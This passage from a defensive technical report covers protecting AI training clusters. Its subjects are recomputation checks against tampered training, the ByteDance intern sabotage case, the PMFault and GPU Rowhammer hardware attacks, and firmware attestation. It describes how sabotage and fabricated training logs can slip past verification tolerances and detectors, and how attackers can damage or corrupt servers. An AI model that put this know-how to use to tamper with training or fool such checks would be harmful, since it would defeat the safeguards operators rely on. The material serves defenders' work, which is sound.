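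Albright thinks the engineers would have blamed their own design, and lost time and morale trying to fix it. Before anyone had confirmed the target, SentinelOne suggested that the errors might cause real structures or machines to fail. Albright doubts that they ever caused any such failures.

The public discovery of fast16 came from a sample uploaded to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, not from a suspicious result. The Hacker News dates the upload to October 2016, and Zetter dates it to October 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found the sample there in 2019 and tried for years to decipher it before he and a colleague did so using AI. When they published, only one of VirusTotal's scanners classed the file as malicious.

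### When a second calculation helps

SentinelOne concluded that checking the results on a separate system would have defeated fast16, unless that system shared the first one's network and security arrangements. Repeating a calculation therefore helps only to the extent that the second machine, its software and its supply path are independent of the first.

Rerunning a calculation on a neighboring server in a training cluster would catch a chip that silently produces wrong results, but not malware that has spread to both servers or sabotage by an administrator who controls both. To catch those, the second server needs its own network and its own administrators. It also needs software from a separate source, because servers installed from the same disk image share any flaws in it. Even separately installed servers may have received their drivers, mathematical libraries or firmware from the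 same compromised supplier.

Complete independence would require another manufacturer's chips and a second implementation of the training code, which few operators would pay for. Most operators could more realistically record which parts the two machines share and accept that the comparison does not test those components.

The second machine also has to repeat real work, chosen at random from the whole run, because the tampering starts only under narrow conditions that a standard benchmark might never meet.

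### Recomputing a training step

A training step turns one saved state into the next. The state consists of the model's parameters, the running averages that the optimiser uses to decide how far to move each parameter, and the position of the random-number generator. A second machine that starts from the same state, with the same code and batch of data, should compute almost the same new parameters.

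To check a stretch of training, the cluster saves a checkpoint at the start, records which data it used, and saves the parameters at the end. The second machine loads the checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares its final parameters with the cluster's. Repeating a whole run from a new random start would be much less useful, because two untampered runs end with different and equally valid parameters.

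Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this method on small models as a way to catch scientists who misreport their training. They measured the disagreement as

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

where $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$ are the saved parameters before and after the stretch, $\hat{w}$ is the recomputed end, and the bars denote distance. An error of 0 means exact agreement. An error of 0.1 means that the two answers differ by a tenth of the distance the parameters should have moved.

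In their scheme, the trainer records a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches of training the verifier will repeat. An operator checking its own cluster should keep that order, so that software on the cluster cannot determine in advance which steps will be repeated. The operator should also compute the fingerprints and make the comparison on the independent system.

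Nguyen and colleagues drew ten stretches of 50 steps from each run. Every run with tampered gradients or corrupted labels failed the check, since the damage affected every stretch. They also tried to judge runs from logged statistics alone, such as the size of the gradients. When a cheater filled part of the log with slightly altered copies of real statistics, the detectors did little better than chance at telling fabricated runs from genuine ones. Training logs, like a plant's sensor readings, can be faked.

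The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters, so the results support the method's logic but provide little evidence of its cost or accuracy on a frontier model. Recomputation also can't detect hardware that runs slowly or wears out early but still produces correct results.

### Why honest results differ

Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

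A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results varies. *Verde* (2025) notes that results differ even between GPUs from the same manufacturer that follow the same arithmetic standard. *Hawkeye* (2026) identifies differences in rounding method and in the treatment of extremely small numbers as other causes, and warns that small discrepancies can build up over a training run until the final model behaves differently. *DiFR* (2025), which covers running finished models rather than training them, also lists the batch size, the software version and the type of GPU. In mixture-of-experts models, the other texts in a batch can affect which sub-network handles a given piece of text.

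One solution is to remove the variation. *DiFR* cites work showing that suitable software can produce identical results as long as the model, implementation and device stay the same. Any difference would then be a fault, and even very small tampering would be detectable. But a second machine with the same device and implementation isn't a very independent check. *Verde* partly solves this with a library that fixes the order of operations across different hardware, so that GPUs of different designs should produce identical results, though they still share the library. *TAO* (2025) notes that methods of eliminating the variation slow computation considerably and take a lot of engineering effort.

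The alternative is to allow a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues repeated stretches of a run they trusted and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw. No honest run failed with two of their three kinds of model. The third was an image classifier whose GPU operations do not give exactly the same result each time. Its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the trial, and about 3% of honest runs still failed. With a tolerance of 0.84, a result can pass even if it is wrong by most of the distance the parameters moved. One stretch passed although nobody had computed its last 15 steps, because its error was 0.58 and the limit was 0.65.

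*TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, by combining the theoretical limit on rounding error with the spread measured in practice. It can trace a disagreement to the operation that caused it. Checking each operation should allow tighter tolerances than comparing results after 50 steps, since errors have less time to grow.

An operator needs to set the tolerance before relying on the cluster, using machines it has good reason to trust. If the cluster is already compromised when the operator measures its normal difference from the second machine, the tolerance will include the effect of the tampering. The errors that Symantec describes in fast16 were far larger than rounding errors, so a clean second machine would have exposed them easily. A smaller, constant bias could pass every check. Averaging the differences over many checks might still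 reveal it, because rounding errors should mostly cancel out, leaving the bias. But two chip designs can also round in consistently different ways, so the operator would have to measure that effect first.

### What checking 1% of steps costs and catches

If the operator recomputes each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching a fault that corrupts $m$ steps is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^m$$

provided that every corrupted step exceeds the tolerance. Checking single steps requires a checkpoint before each one, so it is cheaper to check 1% of the run in blocks of 50. The table compares the two when the corrupted steps are consecutive, as they would be after someone switched the tampering on. It assumes that a block fails if it contains any corrupted step, which is generous, since one bad step in 50 may stay within the tolerance.

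| Consecutive corrupted steps | Caught by single-step checks | Caught by 50-step blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 15,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Either method is fast enough for a persistent fault. At 8.4 seconds a step, the normal speed in Amazon's example, 300 steps take 42 minutes and 15,000 take about 35 hours. A two-month run has roughly 617,000 steps, so even the slower method would leave time to protect most of the run.

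The arithmetic takes about 1% as much computation as the run. On a cluster of 504 GPUs, that is the work of about five GPUs, so a separate eight-GPU server could probably keep up if the model fits in its memory. Storage is the bigger difficulty. A checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 840 gigabytes, at four bytes for each parameter and each of the two running averages that a common optimiser keeps for it. Over the two months, checking single steps would require copying about 5 petabytes of starting checkpoints to the second machine, while checking 50-step blocks would require copying about 100 terabytes. To keep the draw secret until afterwards, the cluster would also have to save a checkpoint every seven minutes, though it could delete most of them after each draw.

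Random checks are poor at catching rare faults. A single corrupted step has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and doubling the number of checks only reduces that to 98%. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the ten random checks had a 1.5% to 12% chance of hitting any one tampered stretch. One bad step probably does little harm to a long run unless somebody designed it to, for example to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Sabotage meant to waste the owner's time has to act more often, which makes it easier to catch. An operator can improve the odds of detection by running extra checks on stretches where the loss jumped or progress stalled.

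When a check fails, the operator can rerun the block on a third machine to find out which of the first two was wrong. If the cluster was wrong, the operator can then run the block on different servers within it. An error on only one GPU suggests a defective chip, while an error on every server with the same software image is a reason to examine the image.

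## The ByteDance case: alleged insider interference with training jobs

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of secretly tampering with the code of his own team's AI training jobs. The alleged interference was all in software. ByteDance denied online rumours that the interference had destroyed GPUs, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026). The case is relevant because it involved real AI training and because the accused was an insider with legitimate access. Defences that keep outsiders off a cluster do little against insiders.

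### The allegation and the suit

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after messages about him spread on WeChat. According to the messages, destructive code had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars (Wu, 2024). ByteDance confirmed malicious interference with model training but called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and gave no loss figure of its own. It also said that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024).

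In a notice of 5 November, ByteDance dated the tampering to June and July 2024 and attributed it to the intern's dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. It then sued him in a Beijing court, which accepted the case on 25 November, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024). The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the claim was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. If they are right, the loss was at most about a tenth of the rumoured figure.

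The intern's account has since changed. In 2024 he repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police, a company insider told Yicai. By October 2026 he had admitted shutting down another intern's program, saying he did it to free computing power for other researchers, and he now calls that wrong, according to *挑战李飞飞*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Bloomberg report. He told a podcast that he did it about five times over ten days, and he still denies tampering with the underlying system, according to Huxiu.

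The court found a breach of contract and ordered the intern to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his pay, according to IT之家, citing Bloomberg. The damages are about 6% of the sum ByteDance claimed. Huxiu describes this as a first-instance ruling, but says in one place that the appeal is undecided and in another that it has been decided but not published. Neither account lists the acts that the court found proven. Stopping a colleague's program could itself be a breach of contract, so the reported ruling doesn't settle whether the intern altered any training code.

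### How the interference came to light

In the public statements that the press reported, ByteDance did not explain how it noticed the interference. The Chinese outlet Jiemian, which Wu cites, reported in 2024 that training had been unstable and fallen short of expectations, and that an internal machine-learning team could not find the cause.

In October 2026, former colleagues of the intern published a technical report with a much more detailed account. Huxiu summarises the report but warns that it is one side's version and that the intern had not yet responded to its new details.

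According to the former colleagues, the trouble began in March 2024 in a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. The model's pictures degenerated into noise. The researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking the storage system, and suspected that the shared disk was losing data. Training recovered after he bypassed the shared disk, downloaded the original model files again from their public source and locked the permissions on them. This comparison with a clean copy suggested that the problem was in the shared files rather than his settings, but it couldn't show whether anyone had altered them on purpose. Months later, the team found the code it now blames in the history of code changes.

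From May to July the problem was in Goku, a far larger video-generation project. At first its runs stopped every two or three days, and later they lasted only two or three hours after each restart. The loss jumped so often that the team had to discard checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked on the problem in shifts around the clock. In a job spread over 100 servers, a single server would produce wildly wrong numbers, but work normally when the engineers removed it and tested it alone. The former colleagues say the intern attended the daily debugging meetings and was in the group chat, so he knew what the team planned to check next.

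On the morning of 30 July, an operations engineer investigating a server that kept failing checked its software as well as its hardware. Somebody had altered that server's copy of PyTorch, the widely used training software, in the part that divides data among the GPUs, so the GPUs processed some data many times and skipped much of the rest. The access logs for the relevant period reportedly showed logins only by the people responsible for the server and by the intern, who was not authorised to use it. When his manager questioned him that day, the intern said he had logged in only to study the code. The next day, by this account, investigators found scripts in his personal storage that matched the faults of the previous months.

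If this is accurate, inspecting the installed files and then the login records exposed the interference. The login records connect his account to the server but not to the edit. The scripts would be stronger evidence, though Huxiu cites no independent examination of them.

Sources also disagree about how long the alleged interference lasted. ByteDance's notice covers two months. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes 2024 accusations from people claiming to be his former co-workers, which cover the same length of time. The 2026 report alleges nearly five months. The longer period may come from a more thorough search of old code. It may also come partly from hindsight, because large training jobs crash often, and a team that has found one deliberate fault will be tempted to blame it for all the earlier crashes.

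### Two accounts that would leave different records

A well-kept job history should make it easy to tell the intern's version from his former colleagues'. Stopping a colleague's program leaves an entry in the scheduler or on the server showing which account sent the command, and frees the GPUs for others. About five such entries over ten days would fit his version. An altered library leaves changed files, and jobs that hang or train badly while still occupying their GPUs. Five months of such tampering should also be visible in old backups and saved checkpoints.

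Huxiu similarly argues that protest against one project's monopoly on GPUs doesn't fit the evidence as a motive, since the interference wasted computing power instead of freeing it, and the first project affected was too small to monopolise anything. This argument depends on the former colleagues' account of what he did, which he denies.

### Controls on code, records and access

In code review, a second person reads a change before it goes into use. Signing ties that approval to particular files. The build system computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short number that changes if they do, and the approver signs it. Servers then refuse to run code without a valid signature. In the ByteDance account, the altered PyTorch was an installed library, which a team's review of its own code would not have covered. The signature therefore has to cover everything the job loads, including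 libraries and configuration. Servers also need to repeat the check during long jobs, since somebody could change a file after the job starts. The check would still miss a change made only in memory, such as fast16's. Signed code can also be harmful, since a signature shows only that somebody approved it.

Reviewing every experiment would slow research badly, because researchers change their code many times a day. A reasonable compromise is to let them run unreviewed code on a limited number of GPUs, in an environment where they can't write to anyone else's files, and to require review for large runs and for any software that projects share. Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* criticises ByteDance for lacking this kind of separation, which it calls "permission isolation". The former colleagues' account also suggests it was lacking, since it describes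 projects sharing a disk and a researcher logging in to a server he had no permission to use.

An operator also needs job records complete enough to rebuild a run exactly. These records include fingerprints of the code, libraries and configuration, the starting checkpoint, the random seeds, the servers and driver versions, and the order in which each GPU read the data. The operator can then recompute a suspicious part of the run on a clean machine.

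The data order is worth checking by itself. In many training setups, the GPUs should between them read each example once per pass through the dataset. Suppose instead that each of $n$ GPUs picks its share at random without regard to the others. The chance that all of them miss a particular example is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

which is about 37% when $n$ is large. A simple count would then show more than a third of the examples missing after one pass, and a similar number of repeats. The count should come from somewhere other than the training software, which may be the thing that somebody altered.

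Logs of logins, file changes and job commands should leave the server as soon as it writes them, and go to a machine that neither the job's owner nor the server's users can change. Chaining the entries makes later edits visible. Each entry $m_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

where $H$ is the fingerprint function. Anyone who changes an old entry has to recompute every fingerprint after it. Whoever runs the log machine could do that, so the machine should send its latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals, say every hour. After that, nobody can rewrite anything older than an hour without creating a mismatch.

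Separation of duties means that nobody can both write and approve a change, or administer both the servers and their logs. It should probably extend to the investigation too. A few people with no write access to the affected project can examine the files and logs without announcing each step in the team's chat. This excludes the engineers who know the system best and may damage relations in a team where nobody has done anything wrong, so it seems worth doing only when the usual debugging can't explain the failures.

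### When failures follow the code

Comparing failures by server, code version and user can narrow down the cause before anyone suspects a person. Suppose a cluster has two racks of identical servers and has run 400 jobs of similar length, half with code version A and half with version B. The table shows how many failed.

| | Version A | Version B | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack 1 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 31 of 200 (15.5%) |
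| Rack 2 | 3 of 150 (2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |
| Both racks | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |

Within each version, the two racks fail equally often. Rack 1's failure rate in the last column is more than twice rack 2's only because rack 1 ran more of version B, so an engineer who looks only at that column will wrongly blame the rack. If version made no difference, the 44 failures should divide about evenly between the two versions, and a split as uneven as 40 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. This assumes the failures are independent, so a job that crashes and restarts twenty times should count as one failure. Otherwise, a single job could produce the whole pattern.

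The next step is to rerun the failed jobs with version A on the same servers. This requires many runs, because when a fifth of runs fail, three in a row will succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) even if nothing has changed. It takes 14 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

Differences between users can confound the comparison in the same way. If one team ran all the version B jobs, the operator can't tell whether the code or something about the team caused the failures until another team runs version B. If the second team's jobs succeed on the same servers, the cause is something specific to the first team, such as its data, configuration or user accounts. That could be interference aimed at the team's project or a mistake in the project's own setup.

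The table must identify the version by a fingerprint of the files actually on the server, not by the label in the job request. In the Goku account, an altered server would have carried the same label as its neighbours. Jobs would have kept failing on that server, and the obvious response would have been to replace its hardware. Reinstalling its software from a clean copy without changing the hardware would have been a better test.

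Even a clear result like the one in the table usually means that version B has a bug. To learn more, somebody has to read the changes between the two versions and find out who wrote and approved them.

### What an insider can still get around

An administrator who controls the logs can delete entries, stop the server from sending them, or invent entries under somebody else's name. Forwarding and chaining help protect against deletion, and numbering the entries makes gaps visible, but none of these measures can detect an entry that was false when the server wrote it. For that, investigators need a record that the same administrator doesn't run, such as the network equipment's own list of connections. The administrators of the two records can still defeat this check by working together.

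Unaltered logs can also point to the wrong person, because they identify an account that somebody else may have used with a stolen password. This matters in a dispute like ByteDance's, where the accused blamed a colleague. Personal accounts protected by physical security keys make such a claim easier to test. AI agents that run jobs should have their own accounts, or their actions will look like those of the researcher who started them.

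The hardest case to detect is probably an insider who makes harmful changes through the proper channels. A reviewer might approve processor settings like the ones that slowed training at Amazon, because they can look reasonable. The records would show who proposed and approved the change, but not whether it was a mistake. Several harmful changes by the same person, all affecting a rival's project, would justify an investigation, though they wouldn't prove intent.

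## Laboratory attacks on server hardware and the firmware checks that answer them

Software can damage the server it runs on. In work published in 2023, researchers destroyed two server processors by changing their supply voltage through the management controller. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers used a memory attack called Rowhammer to cause errors in GPU memory, running only programs that an ordinary user could run. These errors were temporary and physically destroyed nothing, although the latest attack also permanently used up a card's spare memory. Both groups told the manufacturers before publishing. When Sims covered the GPU work in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, no Rowhammer attack had been reported outside the laboratory.

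### PMFault: destroying a processor through its voltage supply

A separate chip, the voltage regulator, supplies a server's processor with power. On many server boards, the regulator also takes commands over a shared bus, which lets administrators monitor and tune the voltage. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, studied what an intruder could do through that bus. They mainly tested a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, a widely used server board, with an Intel Xeon processor. They assumed the intruder had full administrator rights on the server's operating system, but did not have physical access or the management controller's password.

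The management controller shared the bus with the regulator, and the board did little to stop an intruder from taking over the controller or sending commands through it. The researchers could therefore override the voltage the processor requested, and lowering it caused errors in the processor's calculations. In 253 automated trials over about nine hours, 194 gave a wrong result, and 66 of those revealed a secret cryptographic key. The errors were temporary, and the researchers used the same machine for the next trial.

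Raising the voltage beyond the rated range destroyed the processor within seconds. The researchers repeated this on a second, identical chip and then stopped for environmental and financial reasons. The sample is small, but it shows that software alone can do permanent damage.

A smaller voltage increase would probably speed up a chip's gradual wear, but Chen and Oswald did not test this. On an ASRock board, they could only switch the voltage regulator off, and the server stayed down until somebody physically cut and restored its power. Two more Supermicro boards crashed when they lowered the voltage. Those boards belonged to a third party, so the researchers did not try to damage them.

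The researchers reported the problem in spring 2022. Intel found that its own server boards were not vulnerable. In a notice, *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023), Supermicro rated the severity as high and promised cryptographically signed firmware for the management controller. The notice lists the newer X12 generation as affected, but Chen and Oswald had tested one X12 board and concluded that it was not directly vulnerable. That board already checked firmware signatures and blocked direct commands to the regulator. Both may be right, since the notice covers whole product lines.

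Chen and Oswald point out that signed firmware does not remove the underlying weakness, because another flaw could give an intruder the same access to the bus. They recommend a regulator with a hardware voltage limit that no command can raise. They also suggest that processors monitor the voltage they receive. This would also help with detection, because the reading would not come from the regulator or the management controller.

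An investigator with a dead processor would need a copy of the contents of the management controller's memory chip and a voltage history recorded outside the controller. Any malicious firmware would be in that chip, which ordinary malware scanners do not inspect. An intruder who used the controller's existing functions would not need to change the firmware.

### GPU memory errors, from GPUHammer to GPUThor

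GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row many times a second. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, the neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits flip. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

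*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such flips on a separate graphics card for workstations, the NVIDIA RTX A6000. The researchers assumed that the attacker shared the GPU with the victim and could run ordinary programs on it, and that error-correcting code (ECC), extra data that lets the memory repair small errors, was off. They produced only eight flips, but a single flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

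One bit can do this much harm because it can change a number's exponent. The 16-bit format used here has a five-bit exponent, and turning on its highest bit multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the values added to it. The damage is only in memory, so reloading the model from a clean copy removes it. During training, however, the wrong value could be saved in the next checkpoint, and restarting from that checkpoint would not remove it.

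NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. According to the GPUHammer website, this can slow the A6000 by up to 10% and reduce its memory capacity by 6.25%. The A6000 appears to store one byte of error-correcting code for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit in that block and detect two. If three bits flip, the correction can produce bad data without any warning.

This protection held for about a year. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that three more research teams published GPU attacks in April 2026, some of which gave the attacker control of the host computer's memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that ECC still stopped all of these attacks, and they present a way to disturb rows much more intensely. They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC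 off, they got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. Most were isolated flips that ECC could have corrected, but 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. The A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset it. A reset takes about 0.3 hours on a cloud server, so the share of time lost is

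$$\frac{0.3}{1.02 + 0.3} \approx 23\%$$

where 1.02 hours is the average time between errors. That is about five and a half hours a day. An owner would notice such a loss, but might well blame a bad card.

The lasting effect also makes the card look defective. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank, a block of many rows, has only eight spares. A ninth error in the same bank flags the card as eligible for return to the manufacturer, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues discuss deliberately triggering this flag as a form of warranty fraud. The flag alone therefore does not prove that the memory was faulty. The paper does not report any physical damage to the retired rows, so they might pass an ordinary memory test by the manufacturer.

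These results do not carry over directly to large training clusters, which mostly use GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM. The researchers saw no flips on the HBM cards they tried. Newer data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. Smaller clusters and shared research systems are more exposed. OSG, a US consortium that pools computing power for research, warned its members in OSG (2026) that its pool had included two GPU models with the same class of memory as the GPUs that were attacked, though NVIDIA has not confirmed that either model is vulnerable.

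NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. As OSG summarises it, a driver update alone does not fix the problem, and operators should keep ECC on, review who shares each GPU, and restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. NVIDIA says this restriction can block or substantially limit an attacker's route from the GPU to the host. But Lin and colleagues report gaining full control of the host with the restriction on, using one triple flip that ECC had miscorrected. That is a single exploitable error on a single card, but it shows that the restriction is not a complete defence.

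The attack leaves traces in the error records. Corrected errors increase a counter, uncorrectable ones appear as resets and retired rows, and NVIDIA recommends monitoring all three. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so an operator should record its value at short intervals and look at the rate as well as the total. A triple bit flip that ECC misses retires no row, so recomputing some training steps on another machine is a better way to catch it.

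Chen and Oswald's PMFault attack requires administrator rights, but GPUThor may let an ordinary user gain them on a shared server with one of these cards. Neither paper combines the two attacks.

### Why a compromised management controller is a special problem

The management controller both changes a server's settings and reports on them. Malicious firmware on it could slow the fans while reporting a normal speed, much as Stuxnet hid its attacks at Natanz. A technician at a plant can check a reading by fitting another gauge, but many of a server's sensors connect only to this controller.

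Operators can sometimes check a setting in more than one way. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that they can read a GPU's ECC setting through either the management controller or the server's main processor. If the two readings differ, one of them is wrong.

The controller also usually installs its own updates, so compromised firmware could accept an update, report the new version number and leave itself in place. The version number on the controller's web page is therefore weak evidence of which firmware is running.

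Different manufacturers may use the same controller software, so a second server from another brand is not always an independent check on the first. GIGABYTE warned in *Firmware Update for Security Vulnerabilities Associated with AMI MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller* (December 2022) of flaws that could let an attacker control a server remotely, install malware on it or permanently disable it. The software came from AMI, which also supplies other server makers.

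### How a server proves which firmware it is running

A controller that may be compromised cannot be trusted to verify its own firmware, so the check has to start in hardware that the firmware cannot alter. NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resiliency, SP 800-193, divide the defence into protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and restoring a working version.

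Firmware checks start with a hardware root of trust, a small circuit with fixed code that runs before anything else and holds a secret key. It may be a separate chip on the board or a block inside a larger chip. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is designed to be built into data-centre processors and GPUs.

During measured boot, the root of trust computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the first piece of firmware before letting it run. Each piece then fingerprints the next before running it. A protected register combines the fingerprints in order, using the same chaining that makes old log entries hard to change. Firmware can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious third stage can't erase the fingerprint that the second stage took of it. Measured boot only keeps a record, so a well-protected server also uses secure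 boot, a separate feature that refuses to run firmware without a valid signature.

The next step is attestation, in which a separate machine, the verifier, sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs that number together with its fingerprints, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. Like a watermark in a cooling plant, the random number exposes replayed data, because a recording of an earlier valid answer would contain the wrong number. SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages, so a verifier can check a GPU, a network card and a management controller in much the same way.

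Caliptra also derives signing keys from the fingerprints. In simplified form, the key is

$$k = \text{KDF}(s, H(f))$$

where $s$ is a secret inside the chip, $H(f)$ is the firmware's fingerprint and KDF is a function that turns its inputs into a key. Altered firmware has a different fingerprint and gets a different key, so it cannot sign as the original.

The verifier then compares the fingerprints with known-good values. The manufacturer can supply these, but the operator also needs its own list of approved versions, because an old release with a known security flaw is still genuine.

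If the comparison fails, recovery hardware replaces the firmware with a protected copy. This hardware must not depend on the firmware it is replacing. It should also block recovery to any version older than the operator allows, or an intruder could use recovery to bring back an old flaw.

### An audit that finds an unapproved version

Suppose an operator audits one eight-GPU server. The verifier is on a separate network with its own administrators, and it requests a signed report from each device. All the signatures are valid, and the reports list the following firmware releases.

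| Device | Approved | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | 14 | 12 |
| Main processor's boot firmware | 8 | 8 |
| GPUs (all eight) | 31 | 31 |
| Network cards (all eight) | 22 | 22 |

The fingerprint from the management controller matches the manufacturer's value for release 12, so the firmware is genuine but two versions too old. A fingerprint that matched no release would be more alarming, though it could still come from an unregistered custom build.

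The operator first takes the server out of service without restarting it, because a restart could destroy evidence in the controller's memory. Staff save the signed report and the event log, and use separate equipment to copy the contents of the controller's firmware chip. Reinstalling release 14 straight away would correct the version but erase the best evidence of how the wrong one got there.

They then look for an ordinary explanation. The maintenance records show that a technician replaced the server's main board nine days earlier, using a spare that had been in storage since before release 13. Four other servers received boards from the same batch, and the verifier finds release 12 on all of them, so old stock is probably the cause. If there were no repair record and the previous week's report showed release 14, somebody must have installed the older version, and the next step would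 be to check the login records.

Even if the explanation is innocent, the server ran for nine days with any flaws that releases 13 and 14 fixed. Staff therefore check its settings and accounts before using the recovery hardware to install release 14. The verifier then sends a new random number, and the server returns to service only after its new report matches the approved list. Auditing the server daily and after every repair would have cut the nine days to at most one.

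### What attestation misses

Attestation identifies the firmware but does not show that the firmware is being used safely. For example, one of PMFault's routes to the regulator used a working function of the controller's existing firmware, so a fingerprint of that firmware would have matched the manufacturer's value while the processor burned out. Attestation would also miss the GPU memory attacks, which change no firmware, and poor processor settings like the ones that slowed training at Amazon.

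Some systems also fingerprint important settings, which helps if the operator has decided what the correct values are. Limits that change during normal work have no single correct value, so the operator needs an allowed range for them, a record of who changed them and an independent measurement of the result.

Attestation can also be incomplete. Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive programs and can attest to them, did not cover the management controller, so Chen and Oswald could corrupt calculations inside the protected area without changing the attestation. SGX also could not detect how the board connected the regulator to the bus. Chen and Oswald warn that a compromised plug-in card, possibly including a graphics card, might reach the same bus on some boards. An audit should therefore list every device that can send commands to the power supply and note which ones can attest.

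A report taken at startup also becomes less informative over time, because it describes the firmware the device loaded, which may differ from what is in memory weeks later. Eclypsium's demonstration altered a model's parameters in memory, and a fingerprint of the firmware doesn't include those parameters.

Faults built in at manufacture are even harder to detect. A board with a weak power component can run the correct firmware and pass a firmware check. If somebody compromises the manufacturer's build system, the malicious firmware will have a valid signature, and its fingerprint will be on the manufacturer's list. An operator can inspect a sample of boards, test them under load before use, and compare batches from different factories. A batch that fails early is still much more likely to have a quality problem than to have been sabotaged. Accusations about hardware implants need particular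 care, since Chen and Oswald describe the best-known one, a 2018 Bloomberg article about tiny chips on Supermicro boards, as widely disproven.

### Deployment on AI servers in 2026

By 2026 many of the parts needed for these checks were on the market. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to sign reports about their firmware since the Hopper generation of 2022, and NVIDIA provides reference values for checking them. NVIDIA designed the reports mainly for confidential computing, in which a customer wants proof that the cloud provider can't read its data, but an operator can also use them to look for tampering. Caliptra will spread more slowly, because chipmakers have to design it into the chip and an update can't add it to servers already in use.

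Signature checks on management controllers are common but have had repeated flaws. In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed errors in its firmware verification that affected boards from the X11 generation to the X14. A year later it disclosed two more, which could let an attacker with high privileges install a specially crafted firmware image. At least one board, the X11DGQ, needed a fix both times. Operators therefore have to update their lists of approved firmware whenever such a notice appears, or their audits will keep passing firmware with a known flaw in its signature check.

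Outsiders can't easily tell how many AI operators collect these reports and act on them. In August 2026, OSG gave its members more basic advice, telling them to find out which GPUs and memory types they had and to verify that ECC and the restriction on host memory were turned on.

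## Cooling and backup power: exposed equipment and physical cross-checks

Attestation can verify a server's firmware, but it rarely covers the pumps, chillers and backup batteries that keep the server running. Controllers for this equipment are often networked so that staff and contractors can adjust them remotely. In 2026 researchers disclosed ways to take over two kinds of controller used in data centres, and intruders in France remotely overheated the fridges of several hundred supermarkets. A defender can check cooling equipment without trusting its software by comparing the electricity entering a rack with the heat leaving it, because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat.

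### Flaws in two kinds of plant controller

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs servers on batteries during a power cut and protects them from voltage spikes and dips. A network card in the UPS lets staff manage it remotely. Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) describes serious flaws in Vertiv's UPS network cards and in Trane's Tracer SC+, which controls a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. An intruder who could reach either device over the network might have been able to take control of it without a valid login.

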